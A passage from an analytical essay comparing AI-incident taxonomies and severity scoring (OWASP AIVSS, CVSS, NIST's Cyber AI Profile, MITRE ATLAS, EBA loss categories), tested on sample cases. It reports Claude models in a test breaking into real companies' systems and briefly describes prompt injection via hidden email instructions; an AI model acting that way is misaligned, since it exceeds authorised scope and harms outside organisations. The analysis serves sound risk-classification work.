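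The paper also contains arithmetic errors. It prints the CVSS formula with an extra factor of 1.08 when scope is unchanged, which would raise the 7.5 in the data-exposure example to 8.1. Most of the printed scores fit FIRST's formula, so the extra factor is probably a misprint. But one jailbreak with a printed score of 5.4 should score 3.7 under FIRST's formula, and two attacks with identical inputs have scores of 7.5 and 7.1.

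### A scoring system for AI agents

OWASP has since developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) specifically for agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP argues that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. An attacker who can insert commands into a database through a passive reporting tool can already do harm, but an agent with the same flaw might also read the results and email them to a competitor.

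An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. Version 4.0 replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to systems beyond it, which suits agents connected to other software. The assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. The formula is:

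Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 0.5 if there is no known attack. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

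In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, or High, with no mitigation. In such cases, OWASP advises organisations to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw.

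This result depends on a debatable rating. OWASP gives the assistant 1.0 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's scoring guide reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their prompts or settings. A rating of 0.5 would make the final score 6.7, or Medium.

AIVSS scores also vary even less than CVSS scores, at least in OWASP's ten worked examples. The examples' CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a security team would give seven of the ten risks equal top priority. The examples are all serious risks without mitigation, so a company's own list would probably vary more.

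The AIVSS formula can also produce a score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. Strong mitigation reduces OWASP's first example from 9.9 to 6.6, although its CVSS score is 9.4. The formula has no equivalent of the CVSS rule that a flaw without impact scores 0. If an assessor gave the wrong answer a CVSS score of 0 and the chatbot's factors added up to 2, the AIVSS score would be 1.9, entirely because of the kind of system the chatbot was.

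The intruding agent is closer to the cases OWASP intended to cover. OWASP's tool misuse category includes failures of an agent's reasoning or alignment, and the Claude models had both autonomy and powerful tools. An assessor would still have to start with CVSS and decide what privileges the attacker needed, even though the attacker was the agent itself.

### Disagreement over ordinary software flaws

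Organisations also disagree about the severity of flaws unrelated to AI. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CVSS 3.1 ratings from the National Vulnerability Database with those from the organisations that assign CVE numbers. The data ran to January 2025 and included 44,180 flaws rated by both sources.

For 194 of 266 organisations (73%), the median flaw's rating differed from the database's in at least one of the eight metrics. Part of this may reflect which flaws were rescored for the database. If every flaw that wasn't rescored counts as agreement, the share falls to 48%. In the statistical analysis, the final scores differed for about 61% of roughly 44,000 flaws. Oracle's ratings were the closest to the database's among the 20 largest sources, while those from the vulnerability catalogue VulDB typically differed in three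 metrics.

Some organisations' own ratings were inconsistent. The researchers found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws that shared a description, type of weakness and affected product. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of these groups, and the database's within 62. This doesn't prove that any of the ratings were wrong, because companies often reuse a standard description for flaws that differ in their details.

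The researchers asked the database's staff, six of the organisations and seven other experts to explain the differences. Some were legitimate. For example, a Linux distributor might rate a flaw lower than the original developers because its version has a protective feature switched on by default. Others came from missing information, since the database's analysts may assume the worst when a description is short.

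Attack complexity, user interaction and impact caused much of the disagreement. Llama 3.2 also got user interaction wrong in the study of attacks on language models, where it counted the attacker as the user. These metrics were already hard to apply before AI products added further doubts about impact.

Agreement and the quality of descriptions have both improved since 2025, but older data still make it harder to train a program to predict severity. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 40% when a program trained on one organisation's ratings was used to predict another's. The program may have learned how cautious the first organisation is as well as how severe the flaws are.

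### From threats to annual losses

A finance director cannot use a severity score to work out how much money to set aside. Huwyler (2025) proposes a taxonomy for that purpose in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. It groups 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's decline as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler links the domains to confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational losses. A privacy incident, for example, leads mainly to confidentiality and legal losses.

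The chatbot's wrong answer fits the taxonomy's category of unreliable outputs, which includes factual errors that nobody provoked. Air Canada suffered a legal loss and perhaps some damage to its reputation. The same case could score 0.0 under CVSS, so the taxonomy is more useful to a firm that wants to know what its chatbot might cost.

The data leak could go in any of three domains, because the taxonomy puts prompt injection under misuse, leakage of sensitive data under privacy, and "data exfiltration" under theft of intellectual property. The taxonomy mixes causes with impacts, as the bakery's list did. Other entries also overlap. A tainted open-source model is classed as poisoning, but a compromised pre-trained model is classed as a supply-chain threat.

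This matters once a firm starts adding up money. The simplest estimate of annual loss multiplies the expected number of incidents by the average loss from each. Here is a calculation for an online shop, with invented numbers:

| Kind of incident | Incidents a year | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection exposes customer records | 2 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Other misuse | 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
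| Other privacy incidents | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $480,000 |

Suppose the security team files the prompt injections under misuse, and the privacy office files the same incidents under privacy. Misuse then comes to $380,000 and privacy to $400,000. The total of $780,000 is $300,000 too high because it counts the prompt injections twice.

The error can also lead to a bad purchase. A filter that costs $400,000 a year and prevents all the prompt injections would save the shop only $300,000, but the double-counted figures would put the savings at $600,000.

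The shop can safely split an incident's cost between several kinds of loss, as long as it counts every dollar once. For example, it could divide each $150,000 into $70,000 for notifying customers, $50,000 in fines and $30,000 in lost business. But it needs to assign each incident a single primary domain, like the single primary event in Politano's scheme, and could record the other domain as a tag.

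Huwyler recommends a more elaborate method, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a number of incidents for an imaginary year, draws a loss for each and adds them up, then repeats this many times. The firm might set its reserve at the amount that losses exceed in only 5% of the simulated years. The simulation accounts better for rare, expensive years, but it would treat the shop's duplicate entries as separate incidents. The firm also needs good estimates of frequency and loss, and Huwyler's paper gives no figures for either.

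To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and every one fit into a domain. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36, supply chain for 7 and the other six domains for 9. The paper's methods and results sections disagree about the period covered and the most common failures. The methods section says the incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common. In the results section, the period is 30 May to 17 November 2025, misuse is the most common, and Huwyler explains why there were so few cases of bias.

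Even if the results section is right, complete coverage is a weak test of the categories. Huwyler defines misuse broadly, as use for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and 61% of the cases fell under that definition. Complete coverage shows that the categories were exhaustive for this sample, but not that they were mutually exclusive. Huwyler does not report having a second person classify the same incidents, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

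The incidents also came from a database of failures that somebody had noticed and reported. The intruding agent could go in that database, though its domain is unclear. "Misuse" fits poorly because nobody deliberately used the Claude models to attack real companies, and "unreliable outputs" doesn't describe a break-in well. The diffuse effect on jobs would be missing because none of the nine domains covers it, and the five kinds of loss fall on the firm that uses the AI, not on a graduate it didn't hire.

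Huwyler did not compare the taxonomy's estimates with what incidents actually cost, which would be the most important test for a taxonomy meant to estimate losses.

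## The NIST Cyber AI Profile and lists of attacks on AI

CVE records and severity scores deal with one flaw at a time. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers an organisation's security work as a whole. Version 2.0, from February 2024, is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for an organisation to achieve. NIST calls these outcomes subcategories and groups them under six functions:

- Govern: set a strategy and policies for cybersecurity risk, and monitor them.
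- Identify: find out which systems and data the organisation has, and what threatens them.
- Protect: use safeguards such as access controls, staff training and backups.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: contain an incident and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover: restore the affected systems and operations.

The functions classify work, so a single incident usually involves several of them. To deal with a leak like EchoLeak, a company would need to know which staff use Copilot (Identify), limit the files it can open (Protect) and be able to switch it off (Respond). Counting incidents by function would therefore make little sense, but a company can check its defences against the outcomes to find gaps.

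In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that applies the framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It keeps all 106 subcategories and covers each under three focus areas, which makes a grid of 318 cells. Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend is about using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI.

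The draft does not define AI. Megas and colleagues use the term in its broadest sense, which includes search engines and rule-based expert systems. This makes Air Canada's chatbot easier to classify, because an assessor does not have to find out how it worked.

### One subcategory in three focus areas

Under PR.AA-01, a subcategory of Protect, organisations should manage the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. In practice, this mostly means accounts and passwords. Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

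Under Secure, Megas and colleagues advise giving AI systems their own accounts so that the organisation can trace their actions. If the wholesaler's agent logs in as an accountant, the records will list the agent's payments as the accountant's. With a separate account, the wholesaler can see which payments the agent made, and can lock the agent out while the accountant keeps working.

Under Defend, the wholesaler could use AI to flag unusual logins that fixed rules might miss, such as one with the accountant's password at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer. An AI agent that responds to such logins would need a traceable account too.

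Thwart covers cases such as a criminal using AI to write a convincing email that tricks the accountant into giving away the password. Megas and colleagues note that AI makes such attacks easier, but they advise only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

They also give each cell a priority from 1 to 3. PR.AA-01 has a 1, the highest, for Secure and Thwart, and a 2 for Defend. An old safeguard can become more urgent, so a cell can have top priority without containing new advice. But a reader could easily take the 1 to mean that AI has changed what the wholesaler should do. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" that draws on observation and expertise, so other experts might well choose differently.

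NIST later considered rating how much AI changes the work, from "minimal" to "substantial". In a mock-up for PR.AA-01, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) rates the change "minimal" for Secure, where the advice is specific to AI, and "substantial" for Thwart, where standard practices apply. The text beside the ratings supports the reverse, though the ratings may have been placeholders.

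### What commenters asked for

NIST received more than 1,400 comments during the public comment period and at a workshop in January 2026. According to NIST's account of the workshop, participants supported the Profile and thought it was on track to provide a consistent AI taxonomy for all industries. They wanted more examples involving AI agents, use cases for settings such as industrial control systems, and a format they could filter or feed into software. They also asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon be out of date, which will be hard to do while adding examples.

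The Cybersecurity Coalition, an initiative of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, also asked NIST to say more about agents. It wanted NIST to address how an organisation can tell a human's account from an AI system's, particularly when no person is supervising.

NIST set out its proposed changes before a series of online working sessions in spring. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on technical content, NIST preferred to add advice on agents only to the subcategories where agents make a difference. It thought organisations would find a separate section harder to apply, and that mentioning agents throughout would overemphasise them.

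Commenters had found the priorities unclear, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on the Profile's contents favoured dropping them. An organisation that used two profiles with conflicting priorities would have to reconcile them itself, and others in its industry might do so differently. A security team might also struggle to get funding for work that NIST had ranked lowest, even if that work was critical to its organisation.

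Some commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply." Stakeholders had consistently told NIST to build on existing practice rather than invent something new for AI, and this works for some tasks. For example, NIST points out that encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is no different from encrypting other stored data. But the commenters thought the phrase obscured differences, and gave prompt attacks and theft of the weights as examples of risks that go beyond what standard controls cover.

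NIST prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified," which more accurately reflects how much it knows. But its preferred definition of the new phrase is still that existing security activities are sufficient, within acceptable risk. NIST can't conclude that just from not having identified a difference, especially for agents, which commenters thought the draft had neglected.

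The Profile was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, when NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST plans a fuller public draft and another workshop before the final version. "SI" stands for superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "AI". Anyone searching NIST's documents now needs to use both terms.

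### Attacks by goal, step and weakness

For details of particular attacks, Megas and colleagues refer readers to other publications, including NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models. OWASP has a separate list for agents.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. The March 2025 edition, AI 100-2, separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. Attackers of either kind of system may want to stop it working, make it give wrong results or extract private information. These goals correspond to availability, integrity and confidentiality. For generative AI, NIST adds "misuse enablement", getting round the restrictions on what a system may produce.

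NIST also describes when in the system's life an attack happens, what the attacker can do and how much the attacker knows. Suppose a spammer marks thousands of junk emails as "not spam" so that a filter will learn to let them through. The goal is to violate integrity, the attack happens during training, and the spammer can influence the training data without knowing how the filter works.

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft with the same title and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, with a new index for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps goals, stages, capabilities and knowledge as parts of the hierarchy.

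MITRE ATLAS sorts methods of attacking AI systems by the step of the attack. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) compare it to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has a column for each tactic, such as getting in, avoiding detection or taking data out, and each column lists techniques, the methods an attacker might use at that step. EchoLeak would need several entries, because an email had to reach the user, Copilot had to follow the hidden instructions, and the data had to leave the company. A technique can also appear in more than one column. For example, fooling a classifier with an altered input could get an attacker in, hide an attack already under way or be the final aim.

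OWASP's two lists have ten entries each and come closest to sorting by weakness, but they mix in other kinds of entries. In the 2025 list for language models, "Excessive Agency" is a weakness, "Prompt Injection" is an attack and "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is an impact. EchoLeak fits at least the last two. The bakery's list has the same fault, but it does less harm in lists meant to raise awareness.

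The same attack often has different names:

| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page that the AI reads | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt Injection, or Agent Goal Hijack in the list for agents |
| A user talks a model into breaking its rules | Direct prompting attack | LLM Jailbreak | Prompt Injection |
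| An altered image fools a classifier | Evasion | Evade AI Model | No separate entry |
| Costly requests overload the system | Availability breakdown | Denial of AI Service | Unbounded Consumption |

A mapping from ATLAS to OWASP's list for language models would lose the difference between hidden instructions and jailbreaks. NIST's terms also vary within its essay on agents, which refers to "goal hijack" and "instruction hijacking" and elsewhere gives indirect prompt injection as an example of "tool misuse". The first two terms describe what happens to the agent's instructions, and the third describes what the agent then does.

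The cases a list includes can also affect which problems look common. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset named after ATLAS, in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. The CVE Program's working group, by contrast, emphasised that most issues arise in applications. Both claims could be true of their own cases, since research on attacks tends to focus on models while CVE records describe products, but neither shows what a typical company should expect.

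### Events without an attacker

NIST's attack taxonomy doesn't cover the wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, because no attacker caused it. If someone had tampered with the chatbot to make it give the same answer, NIST could have classed this as an integrity attack, even though Moffatt would have lost the same amount of money.

The Cyber AI Profile is less clear, because Megas and colleagues exclude anything beyond cybersecurity but discuss false answers in several places. Under PR.AT-01, on staff training, they advise teaching security analysts to spot a model's hallucinations, or invented facts, before acting on them. That advice covers AI used for defence, not customer service. But under GV.OC-04, on services that outsiders depend on, they recommend telling users about an AI system's known limitations and what to do when it makes a mistake. One assessor could put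 the airline's wrong answer under GV.OC-04, while another could exclude it because nobody threatened the airline's security.

OWASP's 2025 list for language models has an entry for "Misinformation", with the Air Canada case as an example. The list therefore covers more than attacks, even though it comes from a security organisation.

The intruding agent fits two of the Profile's focus areas. The companies whose systems the Claude models entered would classify the incident under Thwart, as an AI-enabled attack. Megas and colleagues describe agents that can carry out an attack from scouting to data collection, but they assume that an adversary is using the agents. The people running the tests would classify the incident under Secure, as a failure to contain their own AI. A supervisor who collected reports from both sides could count one incident twice.

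NIST's proposed additions would help with the second view. They include separating test systems from live ones and preparing a response to "unintended autonomous actions". NIST also asks whether agents introduce a risk of "goal drifting". That term fits Anthropic's account poorly, because the models recklessly pursued the goal they had been given, against the wrong targets.

ATLAS is a poor fit because it catalogues attacks on AI. ATT&CK, the older, related framework, could describe much of what the models did in the victims' networks, since scanning a system or publishing a malicious package is the same step whether a person or a model does it. OWASP's list for agents includes the category "Rogue Agents", which covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. This seems the best match, but "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" is also defensible.

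AI's diffuse effect on jobs has no place in the Profile or any of these lists of attacks.

### Should AI security and AI safety be separate?

AI security usually means protecting AI systems from attackers, while AI safety is about preventing harm from the systems themselves, including through errors and unintended behaviour. The Hacking Policy Council, which promotes vulnerability disclosure and independent security testing, asked NIST to distinguish cybersecurity risks from concerns such as bias and hallucinations. The council argued that people find, confirm, reduce and disclose the two kinds of problem in different ways, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the council.

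For example, a researcher who finds a way to steal data from a chatbot should usually tell the vendor first, because publishing the method would help thieves. But if a chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline, the company should warn customers immediately.

An attacker can also make a rare failure frequent. Suppose one message in 10,000 makes a clinic's chatbot reveal another patient's appointment. With 20,000 ordinary messages a month, the clinic should expect about two leaks a month. An attacker who discovers a wording that works can send it repeatedly, so the clinic can't use the average error rate to estimate the danger from an attack.

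The case against separating attacks from errors is strongest when an incident has just begun. A company that sees its AI agent copying files to an outside server may not know whether someone has hijacked the agent or the agent has misunderstood its task. If the security team handles only attacks and the AI team only errors, the two may argue over whose problem it is while the copying continues. The answer can change even during a long investigation, as it did in Anthropic's between July and September.

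Many safeguards also reduce the damage from both hijacked and mistaken agents, including limited permissions, detailed logs and an off switch. NIST recommends rollback and kill switches against agents' "malfunction or misuse". In the intrusion case, cutting off the internet connection would have protected the outside companies whether or not the models had identified their targets correctly.

NIST has already moved towards handling attacks on AI systems together with other AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers both attacks and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST also plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

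A single taxonomy still requires difficult choices. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source collection of flaws in AI systems, uses one scheme with three domains: security, ethics and performance. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce its categories, and the wrong answer could go under either "Generative Misinformation", in ethics, or "Accuracy", in performance. The effect on jobs is hard to place even though AVID has a category called "Socioeconomic safety", because AVID's entries concern flaws in particular models, datasets or systems.

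The arguments for separation mostly concern what to do once the cause of an incident is known, while the arguments against it concern what to do before then. An organisation could therefore contain every AI incident with the same procedure and record whether an attacker was involved. Investigators could correct that record later, and disclosure rules could depend on it. This is compatible with the Hacking Policy Council's request, since the council wanted organisations to manage both kinds of problem but handle them differently.

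## Operational-loss categories for European banks

Banks record losses from attacks and losses from mistakes in the same database. If a thief empties an account or a clerk pays the wrong customer, the bank files the loss under operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. If a bank's chatbot misled a customer, as the airline Air Canada's did, the bank could therefore record the loss there, but most of the cybersecurity schemes have no category for it.

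Recording these losses by type lets supervisors compare banks. In the European Union, a bank must keep such records once its business indicator, a measure of how much business it does, reaches €750 million. Each year it adds up its net losses of at least €20,000 (or €100,000 in some cases). The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed rules for banks, published new categories for these losses in August 2025 and explained its choices in *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025).

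In the EU, the capital a bank must hold against operational risk depends on the business indicator, not on the loss categories, so a bank cannot reduce it by filing a loss under a different category.

### Seven event types

The EBA started with seven event types from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards. The committee has not updated them since Basel II, an earlier version of its rules, but most banks already use them. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column shows how many categories the EBA created within each type.

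| Event type | Example | EBA categories |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader enters false positions to hide losses | 3 |
| External fraud | A criminal empties a customer's account with a stolen password | 4 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | The bank compensates an employee it dismissed unfairly | 2 |
| Clients, products and business practices | The bank sells a risky fund to a pensioner who asked for a safe one | 8 |
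| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch | 2 |
| Business disruption and system failures | Card payments stop working for a day | 2 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | An employee types an extra zero into a payment | 5 |

Some of these categories are not strictly events. Damage to physical assets is an impact, and fraud requires intent, which is part of the cause.

### 26 categories and 15 attributes

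To build the more detailed level, the EBA collected the categories banks already used. It kept those that belonged to one event type and split those that belonged to several. It then merged most categories with few or small losses, but kept some that it considered strategically important or expected to grow. An AI category could arguably have qualified on those grounds, but the EBA did not create one.

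The EBA meant the 26 categories to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, with no residual category. But one of them covers any breach of law or regulation that has no place elsewhere in the taxonomy, which looks very much like a residual category for legal breaches. If a loss fits several categories, the bank must choose the "most relevant" one, but the EBA does not define relevance. This rule prevents a bank from counting a loss twice, but two banks could still put the same kind of loss in different categories.

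Banks then label each loss with one or more of 15 attributes, which may overlap. Four describe business lines, such as retail or commercial banking, and every loss must have at least one of these. The other 11 cover misconduct, other legal risk, model risk, cyberattacks, other technology failures, credit risk, market risk, third parties, environmental and social risks, greenwashing, and business continuity.

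The taxonomy is now law. The European Commission adopted it, with some changes, on 28 May 2026 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The regulation took effect on 23 September, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). In its April *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on European Commission's amendments* (2026), the EBA had objected to some of the Commission's plans for the capital calculation but welcomed the new descriptions of the categories and attributes.

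It will take longer to find out how consistently banks use the categories. Banks must assign event types to losses going back to 2016, but assigning categories and attributes to past losses is voluntary. The EBA (2026) has also proposed that banks report every loss above the threshold individually instead of sending totals. The accounting firm BDO's *EBA Simplification Package* gives 31 December 2027 as the first reporting date, and until then banks would report only by event type. The EBA assessed the taxonomy's costs and benefits using expert opinion, which cannot show whether different banks would classify the same losses the same way.

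### Cyber losses as an attribute

The EBA's first draft, from June 2024, had a category for cyberattacks under external fraud. Some of the 19 organisations that responded to the consultation objected that it can be hard to tell a cyberattack from a system failure. They were also unsure whether the category covered attacks that overload a bank's website without getting into its systems.

The EBA removed the category for cyber losses because these losses can occur under several event types, and created a cyber attribute instead. A bank files a loss as external fraud if criminals use email to trick an employee into sending them money, and as a system failure if they overload its website. The bank adds the cyber attribute to both losses so that it can total its cyber losses while keeping each one under its event type.

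The EBA relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risks in finance, to define a cyberattack. DORA also requires banks to report major technology incidents. In these reports, a bank can assign several types to one incident, such as "cybersecurity related" and "process failure", but in its loss records it has to choose a single category.

Like cyber, AI can contribute to different types of loss, since a criminal can use it to commit fraud and a bank can use it to give bad advice. But AI has no attribute of its own, and the regulation mentions it only once, in the description of the category "Model methodology". There the Commission notes that an error due to an AI component "could fall under the scope of model risk".

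### Causes left out

The EBA considered recording the cause of each loss and decided against it. It thought the event types, categories and attributes together were detailed enough for banks and supervisors to identify the main causes.

This seems doubtful for AI agents. Suppose a bank's agent pays €80,000 to a supplier that does not exist. The loss is external fraud if a criminal hid an instruction in an invoice, but an execution failure if the agent misread a genuine invoice and invented the supplier's details. The clerk has to find out the cause to choose the event type, but the bank does not have to record the cause. The same difficulty arose with Politano's rules for AI agents when an investigator did not yet know the cause.

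The EBA's first draft separated intentional from accidental breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules. Respondents replied that risk managers would rarely know whether a breach was intentional when they recorded the loss, and might never find out. They also saw a legal risk in recording that an employee had acted on purpose. The EBA dropped the distinction for those breaches, but it could not drop it for fraud without abandoning two of the seven Basel event types. Banks now consider intention only if they can identify it objectively.

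ORX, an association of banks and insurers that pools data on losses, published a taxonomy of events in 2019 and a separate taxonomy of causes and impacts in 2020. A bank that uses both could record the €80,000 payment as an event and "hidden instruction" as its cause, then change the cause if the investigation found a different one.

### Two places for a faulty model

The EBA put "Model methodology" under clients, products and business practices, and "Model implementation and use" under execution, delivery and process management. Some respondents questioned the split, arguing that banks manage a model from development to use as one process. The EBA kept it, reasoning that the part of a bank that designs a model is generally not the part that puts it into practice.

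As a result, the diagnosis determines where a bank counts the loss. Suppose a model that sets exchange rates for business customers charges too little, which costs the bank €200,000:

| What went wrong | Category | Event type | "Model risk" attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula ignores sudden price changes | Model methodology | Clients, products and business practices | Always |
| A programmer entered the correct formula wrongly | Model implementation and use | Execution, delivery and process management | Always |
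| Staff used the model for a currency it was not built for | Model implementation and use | Execution, delivery and process management | Always |
| The bank failed to update the model's price data | Data management | Execution, delivery and process management | Optional |
| A network failure cut the model off from new prices | Infrastructure and system failure | Business disruption and system failures | Never |

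The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires banks to attach the attribute "Legal risk – Misconduct" to every loss in "Model methodology" and prohibits them from attaching it to any loss in "Model implementation and use". An honest mistake in a formula is therefore labelled misconduct, even though a careless mistake in entering the formula is not. This gives the people who built a model a reason to prefer that a loss be classified under "Model implementation and use".

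An investigator can at least compare a conventional model's program with the written formula. Separating design from use is harder when a bank buys a general-purpose language model, writes instructions for it and lets it answer customers. If the model invents a fee, one clerk could call this an error in the model. Another could say that the model works as well as others of its kind, and that the bank used it in the wrong context by letting it quote fees without a check. The EBA's reason for separating design from use does not help, because the designers work for another company.

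The model-risk attribute is a poor substitute for an AI attribute. It covers any faulty model, including those without AI, and banks can use it in only three of the 26 categories. When an AI system helps a criminal commit fraud or misleads a customer, the bank cannot use the attribute if it files the loss under fraud or customer mistreatment.

### Where the four events land

None of the four test events happened to a bank, so classifying them means imagining that they did.

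A data leak like EchoLeak would leave no entry in a bank's loss data, because Microsoft repaired the flaw in Copilot before any known loss. But suppose an attacker had used the flaw to steal a bank's customer records, and the bank had paid €300,000 in compensation. One clerk would record the loss as "Data theft and manipulation", under external fraud, which does not count as misconduct. Another could argue that the bank had given Copilot too much access and record the loss as misconduct, choosing "Data privacy breach / Confidentiality mismanagement" under clients, products and business practices.

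The Commission may have made this disagreement more likely by changing the EBA's wording, which covered data stolen "by any means", to cover data stolen from "bank systems" in the final version. A clerk could doubt whether an assistant that runs on Microsoft's computers is a bank system. But both clerks should add the attributes for cyberattacks and third parties, so a supervisor who searched by attribute would find the loss whichever category it was recorded under.

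The chatbot's wrong answer cost Air Canada C$812.02, or roughly €560 at the time. A bank would not have to include a loss that size in its annual loss because it is below the €20,000 threshold. If the same answer misled 100 customers and the bank grouped their claims as one event, the loss would be about €56,000 and the bank would have to count it. The EBA also allows banks to use the taxonomy for smaller losses, and one respondent noted that banks often set their own lower thresholds.

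A clerk who did record the award could justify at least four categories. The chatbot gave bad advice before a sale, which fits "Improper distribution and marketing, including sale service failure". The airline also failed in its duty to a customer, which fits "Client mistreatment / Failure to fulfil duties to customer". If the chatbot was a model, "Model methodology" and "Model implementation and use" are possible too. The first three belong to the same event type, so two clerks would often agree on the event type even if they chose different categories. They could still disagree about the model-risk attribute, which is compulsory in the two model categories and forbidden in the others.

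The category for a loss caused by the intruding agent depends on whose loss it is. Suppose one of the organisations that the Claude models broke into had been a bank, and it had spent €100,000 on investigators. One clerk might record the cost under "data theft and manipulation", but that category belongs to external fraud, which requires an act "of a type intended to defraud", and nobody intended to defraud the bank. Another clerk might therefore choose the category for privacy breaches, although that would label the victim's loss as misconduct.

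Even the cyber attribute is uncertain here. DORA defines a cyberattack as a malicious incident caused by a "threat actor", and includes attempts to gain unauthorised access. The models did gain such access, but they were trying to complete what they had been told was an exercise. I expect most clerks would add the attribute anyway, since the bank's systems could not distinguish this access from a malicious attack.

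A bank that had run the tests and compensated the victims would face a different choice. In its July explanation, Anthropic stressed the open internet connection, which points to an execution failure. In September, it explained that the models had discounted evidence and acted recklessly, which points to "Model methodology". The bank would then have to move the loss to another event type and add the misconduct attribute, although nothing new had happened to the victims. Banks expect to make such corrections. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's financial markets, asked the EBA how to report a loss whose amount changes in the same period as the bank corrects its event type.

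The diffuse job effect would not appear, because a bank that hires fewer graduates saves money and has no loss to record. If the bank unfairly dismissed employees and paid them €50,000, it would file the payment under "Inadequate employment practice", but the entry would record only the settlement, not the effect on their careers. The EBA's attribute for environmental, social and governance risks would not apply either, because it excludes a bank's treatment of its own workforce.

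The same limit applies to all harm to outsiders. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the wrong deadline and each loses €50. The customers have lost €50,000, but if only 100 of them complain and are refunded, the bank has lost €5,000, which is below the threshold. One respondent asked the EBA to widen the category on duties to customers to include investors and society. The EBA made no change, replying that new event types would no longer match Basel's one to one. That reply does not address the request, which was to widen a category within an event type. Even a wider category would still contain only the bank's own losses.

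Banks also leave out losses they recover in full within five working days. If an agent sends €500,000 to the wrong company and the money comes back on the third day, the loss data omits the mistake. That is reasonable for adding up losses, but a bank that wants to know how often its agents make dangerous mistakes needs to record them separately.

### Is AI a risk of its own?

In 2026 AI entered the trade publication Risk.net's annual *Top 10 op risks* poll for the first time, in fifth place, and firms were split on whether to treat it as a separate risk or as a driver of risks they already have. The ranking does not settle this question, because listing AI beside other risks already assumes it is separate. The poll also measures what risk managers worry about, which may differ from what costs banks money.

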